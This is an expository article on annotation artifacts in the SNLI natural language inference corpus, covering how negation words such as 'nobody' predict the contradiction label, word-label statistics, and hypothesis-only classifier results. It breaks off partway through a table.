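# Annotation artifacts in the SNLI corpus and the learned link between negation and contradiction

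## How the SNLI corpus was written and labelled

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is a collection of about 570,000 pairs of English sentences. Researchers at Stanford University released it in 2015 for training and testing language-understanding systems. Each pair has a label for whether the second sentence must be true, might be true or must be false, given the first. For each first sentence, crowd workers wrote three second sentences, one for each label, and their wording habits left clues to the labels. The best-known clue is negation. Words such as "no", "never" and "nobody" appear far more often in sentences written to be false, so a model can learn to predict "false" whenever one appears, regardless of the first sentence.

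### The task and its three labels

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of deciding what one sentence, if true, implies about another. The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if it makes it definitely false, and neutral if the hypothesis could be either.

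Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) give one SNLI premise with all three of its hypotheses in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailment is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which follows from counting the people in the premise. The neutral hypothesis is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", which may be true, but the premise gives no motive. The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Someone who saw only this last hypothesis could make a fair guess at its label from the word "not".

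NLI became a popular test because its answers are simple but supposed to be hard to reach. Bowman (2016) argued in *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations* that a system has to output only one of three labels, but can fully succeed only by dealing with quantifiers, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), pragmatic inference and much else. This argument holds only if there is no easier way to get the labels right.

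### Writing captions to order

Earlier NLI collections were too small for neural networks. The Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges offered fewer than a thousand examples each, and SICK, a 2014 dataset, had 4,500 training examples, partly generated by automatic rules. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) wanted a much larger set of human-written sentences, so they recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

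Nearly all the premises are photo captions from Flickr30k, a corpus of roughly 160,000 captions that other crowd workers had written for 30,000 images. About 4,000 pairs from a pilot study use captions from VisualGenome, another image collection. The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses saw the caption but not the photo, because the researchers wanted the label to depend only on the text. For each caption, they wrote three alternative captions. The instructions gave an example of each, based on the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

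| Label | What the worker had to write | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | a caption that is "definitely a true description of the photo" | "There are animals outdoors." |
| Neutral | a caption that "might be a true description of the photo" | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." |
| Contradiction | a caption that is "definitely a false description of the photo" | "The pets are sitting on a couch." |

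A note under the contradiction example explained that the dogs cannot be running and sitting at the same time. The example replaces one activity with an incompatible one and contains no negation.

Workers otherwise had a good deal of freedom. Hypotheses had no minimum length and could be bare noun phrases instead of sentences. A page of frequently asked questions gave some guidance on length and complexity and forbade a few shortcuts, such as reusing one sentence for many captions. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues mention in the slides for their talk, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, that they updated this page about ten times "to discourage overly regular data", so they knew about repetitive writing while they were still collecting data. The hypotheses averaged 8.3 words and punctuation marks, compared with 14.1 for the premises. Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier (2017)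 observed in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* that hypotheses often copy the premise's structure and vocabulary, with a word or short phrase swapped.

Lai and colleagues also note that "definitely true" is stricter than the field's usual standard, under which a hypothesis is entailed if a reader would infer that it is most likely true. In practice, SNLI's workers were less strict. They had no annotation manual and relied on intuition. Bowman (2016) hand-tagged 100 random test set pairs in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* and found that 47 required everyday knowledge of the world, such as knowing that making a snow angel involves playing in snow.

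### Two captions, one photo

The captions solved a problem in earlier NLI datasets. For example, the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may describe two different boats. The wording fits both readings, so the designers of a corpus have to choose between them.

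Bowman and colleagues explain that both choices cause problems. If the sentences may describe different events, almost no pair of ordinary sentences is contradictory, since another boat could always have sunk elsewhere. Only sweeping universal claims can then contradict each other. If both sentences must describe the same event, a premise about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts the hypothesis "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event fits both descriptions, though few readers would call that a contradiction. The choice also affects entailment. For example, "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" means New York.

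SNLI uses the one-event reading, in which both sentences describe the same event, and makes it natural by presenting them as captions for a single photo. A photo of a court appointment could not also be captioned "a man eating a sandwich for lunch", so it no longer seems odd to call that caption false. The convention also helps establish that both sentences refer to the same people and objects. Given a caption about a dog lying in the grass, a worker could safely assume that it was the most prominent dog in the photo, and probably the only one, and write a false caption about that dog.

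In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use the term "reference determinacy" for the assumption that a premise and hypothesis describe the same situation, and show how much labels depend on it. All five annotators chose contradiction for the SNLI premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". If the two sentences could describe different roads or different moments, the label would most likely be neutral.

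Workers therefore had little need of negation when writing a false caption. They could describe any scene that could not be in the same photo, even one unrelated to the premise. Bowman's 100 tagged pairs support this, though the sample is small. Only one hypothesis added a negation absent from the premise, and two were complete non sequiturs. All three pairs were contradictions. Bowman remarked that contradictions made by adding negation are "extremely easy to detect" and had been somewhat common in SICK.

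### Checking the labels

Bowman and colleagues then had other workers relabel about 10% of the corpus, some 57,000 pairs. Four people read each pair and chose one of the three labels, so each pair had five labels, including the original writer's. After finding some random guessing in an early batch, the researchers restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. If at least three of the five labels agreed, that label became the pair's gold label, which experiments treat as correct.

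All five votes agreed for 58.3% of the pairs. For another 32.9%, three or four votes agreed, including the writer's. For 6.8%, the majority chose a different label from the writer's. No label received three votes for the remaining 2.0%, and researchers normally leave those pairs out of training and testing.

Bowman and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement was highest for contradiction (0.77), followed by entailment (0.72) and neutral (0.60), and was 0.70 overall. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) reports that low agreement on neutral pairs is common across NLI datasets, and attributes it to the label covering both pairs on unrelated subjects and pairs whose hypothesis merely adds a detail.

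Outsiders may reject some of the contradiction labels even though agreement on them was high. Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, reread 527 test pairs and judged the gold label wrong more often for contradictions (16%) than for entailments (7%) or neutral pairs (2%). They also noted that SNLI, unlike earlier datasets, allows rather unrelated sentences to count as contradictory, such as one about a surfer in a wetsuit and one about a woman trying to sleep. That may explain part of the gap, since a reader who does not firmly assume that both sentences describe the same photo will see many of these pairs as neutral.

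The validation round covered all 10,000 pairs in each of the development and test sets, but only about 37,000 of the 550,152 training pairs. For the other 93% or so, the label comes from the box in which a worker typed the sentence, so the worker knew the label before writing.

### Balanced labels, uneven words

Every worker had to fill all three boxes for every caption, so the labels are almost equally common. *Hyperbolic sentence representations for solving Textual Entailment* (Petrovski, 2018) reports 33.39% entailment, 33.27% neutral and 33.34% contradiction. A model that always gives the same answer will therefore be right about a third of the time.

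This balance holds for the corpus as a whole, but not necessarily for the sentences that contain a particular word. Suppose a corpus has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and "nobody" occurs in 20 of the contradictions, one of the entailments and one of the neutral hypotheses. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears will be right for 20 of those 22 hypotheses without using the premises. The protocol fixed the number of hypotheses for each label but let the workers choose the words, so if they use "nobody" mainly when they need to write something false, the word becomes a clue to the label.

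Negation appears in about 2% to 5% of SNLI pairs in the development and test sets, depending on the counting method. That is too few for the imbalance in their labels to stand out in summary figures, but even 2% of the 550,000 training pairs would be 11,000 examples.

Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artifacts, which is now the usual name. An annotation artifact is a pattern that comes from how a dataset was written and predicts the label without the reasoning the task is meant to test. They suspected that the framing of the writing task produced these patterns. They stressed that an artifact does not make any individual example wrong. The sentence about a woman not taking money for her sticks does contradict the one about a woman selling them, and a careful reader would label the pair as the corpus does. But the corpus has too few entailment and neutral pairs with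 negation to show a model that a negation word alone does not determine the label. Relabelling cannot remove this kind of artifact, because the labels are already right.

### MultiNLI and fine-tuned models

Much of the research on SNLI's artifacts also uses a later corpus, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They built its 433,000 pairs to cover more than photo captions, which seldom involve beliefs, time or possibility. They took premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, government documents and travel guides, and kept five genres out of the training set so that others could test models on unfamiliar kinds of text. The 387 workers had nearly the same writing task as in SNLI. For each premise, a worker wrote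 one sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation or event, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect".

Williams and colleagues expected the boat problem, uncertainty over whether two sentences describe the same event, to return in MultiNLI because its sentence pairs were not based on photos. To their surprise, it did not. Annotators agreed about as often as in SNLI, with 58.2% of the relabelled pairs unanimous and 1.8% lacking a majority. Negation was again linked to contradiction. Contradictions made up 48% of the development pairs containing negation, although the labels were again balanced overall.

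Most recent models trained on these corpora are fine-tuned. Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of general text (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as SNLI's, to adjust its parameters to one task (fine-tuning). This method raised scores a good deal. The Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* lists 78.2% test accuracy for the best model in the original 2015 paper and 93.1% for a fine-tuned model from 2021.

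A model fine-tuned on a corpus learns the corpus's conventions along with the task. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained model from Google, on SNLI alone and tested it on claims paired with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia, most of which were irrelevant to the claim. The model found 94% of the true contradictions, but only about 8% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions were correct. It recognised 22% of the neutral pairs, compared with 42% for the same model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Models trained on SNLI therefore tend to predict contradiction for unrelated sentences whether or not a negation word is present, so too many contradiction predictions on other kinds of text are not by themselves evidence that a model has learned the negation cue.

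## Counts of negation and other telltale words by label

Several research groups have counted how often each word in SNLI appears with each label, which is the simplest way to look for artifacts. They found that "nobody" appears almost only in contradictions, while "not" is a weaker clue. Both words are rare, so negation has little effect on accuracy over the whole corpus.

### Pointwise mutual information

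If 100 hypotheses contain a word and 90 of them are contradictions, the word's conditional probability of contradiction is 0.9. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used this share to find what they called "give-away" words. Gururangan and colleagues used a related measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

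PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

PMI is 0 if the word is equally common with that label and elsewhere, and positive if it is more common with that label. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the label's probability given the word and the label's overall share. In SNLI that share is about a third for every label, so a word found only in contradictions has the highest possible PMI, about log 3, or 1.10 with natural logarithms.

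A word that occurs only once in the corpus also scores 1.10, so a plain PMI ranking would begin with a long list of words that scored high by chance. To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues smoothed the counts by adding 100 to each before computing the score. They scored single words, but the arithmetic is the same for a bigram, a sequence of two words. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in SNLI's training set, all in contradictions. The table compares "nobody is" with an imaginary word that occurs 20 times, also only in contradictions.

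| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Share in contradictions | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is", raw counts | 1,784 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.10 |
| "nobody is", 100 added | 1,884 | 100 | 100 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 20-use word, raw counts | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.10 |
| 20-use word, 100 added | 120 | 100 | 100 | 37.5% | 0.12 |

The extra 300 occurrences barely change the frequent bigram's count but far exceed the rare word's actual count. Smoothing can also place a common, imperfect clue above a rare, perfect one. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions, and has a smoothed PMI of about 0.90. A bigram found only in contradictions would need roughly 800 occurrences to match that score.

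### The top words for each label

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, listed the give-away words in a subset of 133,629 SNLI training pairs, defined as words with at least 80% of their uses under one label. The table shows the five most frequent for each label, with the number of uses and the share under that label. The counts treat capitalized and lowercase forms as separate words.

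| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| "Humans" (128, 95%) | "tall" (418, 85%) | "sleeping" (1,747, 84%) |
| "least" (78, 92%) | "sad" (322, 81%) | "Nobody" (592, 93%) |
| "activity" (47, 83%) | "first" (298, 87%) | "asleep" (523, 83%) |
| "multiple" (37, 81%) | "owner" (284, 83%) | "couch" (477, 81%) |
| "interacting" (34, 85%) | "birthday" (227, 83%) | "naked" (248, 88%) |

"No", with a capital, comes ninth among the contradiction words, with 134 uses, 93% of them in contradictions.

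The words associated with each label suggest that workers used a different shortcut for each. For entailments, they made the caption vaguer, replacing "guitar" with "instrument" or an exact number with "at least" or "multiple". Gururangan and colleagues found that the five words with the highest PMI for entailment were "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal". For neutral hypotheses, workers added a plausible detail that the caption did not settle, such as a person's height, mood or reason for doing something. For contradictions, they often chose something incompatible with almost any caption, such as the person being asleep, which rules out the activity described, or naked, which rules out any clothes mentioned. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that "cat" is on their contradiction list because so many of the photos show dogs.

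The sample captions in the instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The sample entailment contains "animals" and "outdoors", the neutral caption gives a purpose, and the contradiction contains "couch", which is fourth on Proebsting and Poliak's contradiction list. None of the samples contains negation, so workers did not copy it from them.

The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. According to Gururangan and colleagues, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and a similar share of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Many workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral hypotheses and contradictions.

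No single telltale word appears in much of the corpus. Gururangan and colleagues found "sleeping" in 3.2% of contradictions, "no" in 1.2% and "nobody" in only 0.1%. The figure for "nobody" seems inconsistent with Román Jaimes's count of 1,784 occurrences, which would be about 1% of the 183,000 contradictions in the training set. Capitalization probably explains the difference. "Nobody" usually begins the sentence, so a program that counts only the lower-case form will miss most uses.

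A figure in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2019) fits this explanation. The paper ranks bigrams by how unevenly the three labels are spread, after adding 1 to each count. "Nobody is" comes first, with odds of 222 to 1 in favour of contradiction. Those odds imply a few hundred occurrences at most, again far below 1,784. Both ways of counting put "nobody" at or near the top, but they differ greatly in how common they make it seem.

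### Weighting by frequency

Adding 100 is one way to favour frequent words, and the number 100 is arbitrary. Another way is to multiply the PMI by the number of times the word and label occur together. The result is local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(word, label) = count(word, label) × log [ p(label given word) / p(label) ]

For "nobody is" this gives 1,784 × 1.10, or about 1,960. But "in the" scores about 3,270, although only 42% of its 33,127 uses are in contradictions, because a weak association multiplied by a very large count is still large. Román Jaimes therefore replaced the count with its logarithm and named the result log-frequency LMI (LF-LMI). The logarithm of 1,784 is about 7.5 and that of the 13,900 or so contradictions containing "in the" is about 9.5, so the common phrase loses nearly all its advantage. The two scores produce quite different lists for contradiction:

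| Rank | By LF-LMI | Uses | In contradictions | By LMI | Uses | In contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | in the | 33,127 | 42% |
| 2 | is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% |
| 3 | at home | 1,848 | 93% | on the | 22,755 | 44% |
| 4 | are sleeping | 1,513 | 94% | is sitting | 8,039 | 59% |
| 5 | watching tv | 1,119 | 94% | in a | 34,691 | 39% |
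| 6 | sleeping in | 1,297 | 89% | nobody is | 1,784 | 100% |
| 7 | a cat | 1,718 | 85% | sitting on | 5,774 | 58% |
| 8 | no one | 733 | 93% | at home | 1,848 | 93% |

Three more negation bigrams are in the LF-LMI top fifteen: "are no" (544 uses, 95% in contradictions), "nobody has" (340, 100%) and "is no" (524, 94%). The only one in the LMI top fifteen is "nobody is". Román Jaimes takes this as a sign that LF-LMI is the better detector, and uses it to choose which bigrams to target with new training examples. The ranking suits that purpose, but a model that combines many words can still benefit from a low-ranked phrase's weak association with a label when the phrase occurs 33,000 times.

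### A significance test

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistical test that takes account of both frequency and purity without an arbitrary cut-off. They start from the assumption that no single word should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task, because the answer depends on how words combine. In SNLI, each word should then occur with each label a third of the time. The test measures how far a word departs from that:

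z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of the word's uses under the label, p₀ is the expected share of one third, and n is the number of uses. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation for a word used n times. For "nobody is", the observed share is 1, so the gap between the observed and expected shares is 0.667. The standard error is the square root of 0.222/1,784, or 0.0112, which gives a z of about 60. The imaginary word with 20 uses has the same gap but a standard error of 0.105, so its z is only 6.3. "In the" has a gap of 0.087, but with 33,127 uses its z is about 33.

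Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold of about z = 5, which corresponds to a 1% significance level corrected for testing 28,000 words. All three examples pass. A word used 33,000 times would pass with only 34.6% of its uses under one label, so the test flags far more words than a PMI list does, many of them very ordinary. The words with the highest z for neutral are "for" and "to", which workers need when they add a purpose, and the word with the highest z for entailment is "there".

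A large z is strong evidence that a link exists, but the link itself may be weak. Because z grows with the square root of the number of uses, a larger corpus has more significant words even if people write it in the same way. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random 24% of SNLI's training data. The formula also treats every use as an independent observation, although one worker may have written dozens of "nobody" sentences. The evidence for some words is weaker than their z suggests, though a z of 60 could shrink a lot and still be significant.

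The expected share of one third is open to dispute. People may well use more negation when they contradict each other in ordinary life, and if so, a faithful sample of English would fail the test too. Gardner and colleagues accept this for film reviews, where "amazing" does go with praise, but argue that a test of understanding should still remove the link. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) limits the argument to two tasks, including NLI, where it is "relatively uncontroversial". The presence of "nobody" in a pair of sentences is not by itself a reason to think that one follows from the other.

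### How rare negation is

Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, ran an automatic negation-cue detector over several large collections of English text. Besides "no" and "not", the detector recognises cues such as the negative ending "-less" in "homeless".

| Text | Sentences with negation |
|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.19% |
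| MultiNLI | 22.63% |
| Wikipedia | 8.69% |
| Online book reviews | 22.64% |
| Online film reviews | 28.97% |
| Spoken conversations | 27.43% |
| Written conversations | 29.92% |
| Books | 28.45% |

Negation is about 20 times as common in reviews, conversations and books as in SNLI, and about seven times as common in Wikipedia. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to SNLI's image captions, which describe what is in a picture and seldom mention what is missing.

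MultiNLI's workers also used negation more for contradictions, even though the corpus has as much negation as ordinary prose, so rarity does not explain the link. Gururangan and colleagues found "no" in 7.6% of MultiNLI's contradictions and "never" in 5.0%. Negation is a weaker clue there than in SNLI, though. The most predictive bigram Tan and colleagues found in MultiNLI was "and never", with odds of 8 to 1 for contradiction.

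Hossain and colleagues also read 100 SNLI pairs containing negation and asked whether the label would change if they removed it. In 48% of the pairs it would not. For example, the premise "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" entails that a man is doing things with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt. The label would stay the same in 93% of the neutral pairs, 38% of the entailments and 24% of the contradictions. With only 100 pairs divided among three labels, these percentages are rough.

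The negation mattered in most of the sampled contradictions, so a model that uses both sentences properly would usually give them the same label as a model that relies only on the word "not".

The premise would help in many of the other cases. Hossain and colleagues checked whether the negated part of one sentence matched a part of the other that was also negated. They found such matches in a quarter of the entailments, including one where the premise mentions a homeless man and the hypothesis states that "The man does not have a home." They found none in the contradictions. A negation in the hypothesis therefore means something quite different when the premise contains a matching one, and single-word counts cannot capture this.

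Other corpora, like SNLI, contain few negations that matter. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) examined eight corpora for other tasks, such as question answering and sentiment analysis. In all but one, negation was less common than in general English. In the seven corpora where they could check whether negations mattered, 45% to 100% of them were irrelevant to the answer.

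### Why "nobody" is a stronger clue than "not"

SNLI's premises are image captions, and most describe people doing things. Tan and colleagues point out that a worker can contradict such a caption by replacing the person with "nobody". For example, one premise describes a man singing with a choir, and the false hypothesis is "nobody is singing". This works for nearly any caption that mentions a person and takes little thought. A true hypothesis with "nobody" requires a scene without people, and a neutral one requires a scene where their presence is uncertain, but few captions describe either kind of scene.

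Estimates of how often "nobody" marks a contradiction range from 93%, in Proebsting and Poliak's subset, to 100%, in Poliak and colleagues' count of 52 uses. "No" can be used like "nobody" in phrases such as "no one" and "there are no people", and Poliak and colleagues found 84% of its 31 uses in contradictions. They group both words with "alone" and "empty" as forms of universal negation, and all four are among their ten most frequent give-away words for contradiction.

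"Not" usually denies one particular thing, which the premise may assert, rule out or leave open. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a fighter jet that has landed and a hypothesis that it "is not moving", which SNLI labels as entailment. The sentence about the woman not taking money for her bamboo sticks has the same form but is labeled a contradiction. Proebsting and Poliak list the ten most frequent words with at least 80% of their uses in contradictions. "Not" is missing from the list, though a word needed only 124 uses to be included. This is probably because fewer than 80% of its uses are in contradictions, but it may instead appear fewer than 124 times in their subset.

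In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) counted pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't", the ending in words such as "don't". At least one of these cues appeared in 3.3% of contradictions and 1.1% of entailments. Of the pairs with a cue, 58.4% were contradictions, 20.0% were entailments and the remaining 21.6% were neutral. They did not include "nobody", the strongest cue.

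Dasgupta and colleagues also counted negation in either sentence of a pair, not just in the hypothesis, which weakens the measured link with contradiction. Workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise, so a caption about a man with no shirt appears about equally often with all three labels. If 30% of the negated pairs had negation only in the premise, a third of those would be contradictions, and about 69% of the remaining pairs would have to be contradictions to give 58.4% overall. The premise-only share cannot be much above 60%, because a higher share would produce more entailments than Dasgupta and colleagues found. At that limit, about 96% of hypotheses with negation would be contradictions. The true percentage for these three cues is therefore between 58% and 96%.

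Dasgupta and colleagues repeated the count for the 10,000 pairs whose two sentences share the most words. Contradictions make up only 24.8% of these pairs but 60.0% of those with negation. Negation is a relatively stronger clue where the hypothesis nearly repeats the premise, as one would expect if some workers copied the caption and inserted "not". But the percentages imply only about 50 negated pairs, too few for a precise estimate.

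### How much accuracy the cue can buy

The percentages from Dasgupta and colleagues can also be used to estimate how many examples with each label contain or lack negation. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* reports 549,367 labelled training pairs, or about 183,100 for each label. About 6,000 contradictions (3.3%) and 2,000 entailments (1.1%) therefore contain negation. If those 6,000 contradictions are 58.4% of all negated pairs, there are about 10,300 negated pairs, of which about 2,200 (21.6%) are neutral.

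| Label | With "no", "not" or "n't" | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 6,000 | 177,100 |
| Entailment | 2,000 | 181,100 |
| Neutral | 2,200 | 180,900 |

Entailments with negation are the smallest group, at less than 0.4% of the training set. There are still about 2,000 of them, but contradictions with the same cues outnumber them three to one.

A system that answers "contradiction" whenever one of the three cues appears, and otherwise guesses at random, is right on 58.4% of the 10,300 negated pairs instead of 33.3%, a gain of 25 percentage points. But these pairs are only 1.9% of the training set, so its overall accuracy rises by 25 × 0.019, or about half a percentage point, from 33.3% to 33.8%.

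By Román Jaimes's counts, "nobody is" and "nobody has" appear about 2,100 times in total, all in contradictions. Including them would raise the total gain only slightly, to roughly 0.7 points. "Is sleeping" alone would add 0.36 points, about half as much as all of these negation cues together, because it is common and fairly reliable.

So the negation cue explains very little of a model's score on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labeled 67% of the test set correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Nearly all of that advantage must come from other words and patterns. A model could therefore lose the negation cue without any noticeable fall in its test score, and we can't tell from a high score whether a model relies on the cue.

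The rule matters much more for the pairs it applies to. It gives the wrong answer for all of the roughly 4,200 entailment and neutral pairs with negation in the training set. SNLI's test set contains few such pairs, but more than a quarter of sentences in books or conversations contain negation, so the rule would affect far more predictions there.

These counts show what a model could learn from the corpus, but not whether a trained model follows the rule. A model might label "nobody is singing" a contradiction because it associates "nobody" with that label, or because it compares the sentence with the premise, in which a man is singing. Gardner and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on trained models to see whether single words shifted their predictions.

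## Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

Word counts measure one clue at a time. To measure how well all the clues in SNLI's hypotheses together predict the label, researchers train classifiers on the hypotheses without their premises. These classifiers label 62% to 72% of the hypotheses correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. This result does not show that a model trained on complete pairs relies on the same clues. Experiments that change the premise show that such models do use both sentences, though not reliably.

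### Training without the premise

To build a hypothesis-only classifier, researchers remove the premise from every training and test example, then train a new model on the training hypotheses and their labels. They compare the share of test hypotheses it labels correctly with the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. In SNLI's test set, the most common label is entailment, with 3,368 of the 9,824 labelled pairs, so the majority baseline is 34.3%.

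If a label depended only on how two sentences relate, a classifier without premises could beat this baseline only by luck. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) gives the example hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool," which is true if the premise has two boys swimming in the pool and false if it has two women swimming there. A score far above the baseline therefore shows that some pattern in the hypotheses correlates with the labels in both the training and test sets. The score does not identify the pattern, and it gives only a minimum for how well hypotheses alone can predict labels, since a better classifier might find clues that a weaker one misses.

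### Scores on SNLI and other datasets

Gururangan and colleagues classified hypotheses alone using fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It scored 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% for genres in the training set and 52.3% for other genres, against majority baselines of about 35%. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results. By the estimate in the previous section, negation accounts for less than one of the 33 points gained over the majority baseline on SNLI.

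Tsuchiya used a simpler classifier, a Naive Bayes model, which estimates how common each word is under each label and multiplies these probabilities as if the words were independent. It scored 63.3% overall, recognising 67.5% of the entailments, 61.4% of the neutral hypotheses and 60.8% of the contradictions. Contradictions were slightly harder to recognise than the others because most contain no word as revealing as "nobody" or "sleeping".

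Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten NLI datasets and beat the majority baseline by a significant margin on several. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) report in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that the SNLI classifier, built on a sentence-encoding network called InferSent, beat the baseline by 35 points.

SICK, the smaller dataset from 2014, also describes everyday scenes, but its creators derived its sentences from existing ones with hand-written rules. Tsuchiya's classifier scored 56.7% on SICK, the same as the majority baseline, and Tsuchiya suggests that SNLI's clues may come from letting workers write freely. More than half of SICK's labels are neutral, and the classifier answered "neutral" for all but eight of the 4,927 test pairs. With so few training pairs, it might have done the same even if SICK contained a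 fair number of clues, so the comparison is limited evidence for Tsuchiya's suggestion.

Later groups repeated the SNLI test with pretrained language models. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber used BERT in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). Proebsting and Poliak also used BERT. Srikanth and Rudinger used RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, and Román Jaimes used the much smaller ELECTRA-Small.

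| Classifier | Study | Accuracy on SNLI hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Small | Román Jaimes | 61.6% |
| Naive Bayes | Tsuchiya | 63.3% |
| Naive Bayes | Proebsting and Poliak | 64% |
| fastText | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% |
| RoBERTa | Srikanth and Rudinger | 70% |
| BERT | Feng and colleagues | 70.1% |
| BERT | Proebsting and Poliak | 72% |

Most of the differences come from what each classifier can detect. Naive Bayes uses single words, and fastText adds two-word sequences. BERT and RoBERTa process the whole sentence in order and can, to some extent, recognize words with similar meanings. These advantages add only six to nine points, so most of the information is in single words.

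Proebsting and Poliak also used different data, training on only about a quarter of the corpus and testing on 6,525 pairs. Their Naive Bayes score is still almost the same as Tsuchiya's, so the smaller training set seems to have mattered little. The two-point gap between the BERT classifiers could come from the choice of test pairs or the training settings.

ELECTRA-Small did worse than Naive Bayes from the hypothesis alone, although the same architecture reached 89.4% when Román Jaimes trained it on both sentences. The hypotheses contained the same clues for every model, so ELECTRA-Small's size or training settings probably explain its low score. Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% on SNLI likely comes from spurious correlations. But a model given both sentences may get the same examples right by comparing them.

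### The Hard and Easy subsets

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set in two to find out how much ordinary NLI models depend on the clues. The Easy subset contains the examples that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and the Hard subset the rest. They then trained three leading neural networks of the time on complete pairs and scored them on each subset. The three were the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN).

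| Model | Full SNLI test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

Easy examples make up 67% of the test set, so DIIN's scores of 93.4% on Easy examples and 72.7% on Hard ones give a weighted average of 86.6% (0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7), which matches its overall score apart from rounding. The gap was a little wider on MultiNLI, where DIIN scored 87.6% on Easy examples and 64.1% on Hard ones from familiar genres.

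Gururangan and colleagues concluded that most of the models' success comes from the Easy examples and that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The first claim is true but not very informative, because about 72% of DIIN's correct answers are on Easy examples, and a model equally accurate on Easy and Hard examples would have 67%. DIIN's errors are more informative, since two-thirds of them fall in the Hard third of the test set.

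A model that used exactly the same clues as fastText would score zero on the Hard subset, because that subset consists of fastText's mistakes. DIIN's 72.7% is therefore good evidence that it uses the premise. The 21-point gap could mean that DIIN partly relies on the clues, but there are other possible explanations.

Tsuchiya made a similar split with the Naive Bayes classifier and tested two LSTMs, which are networks that process a sentence word by word. One encodes the two sentences separately, and the other processes the premise before the hypothesis. Tsuchiya then replaced every word of each premise with a symbol for "unknown word" and tested the trained networks again.

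| Network | Premise | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding | normal | 87.8% | 57.8% |
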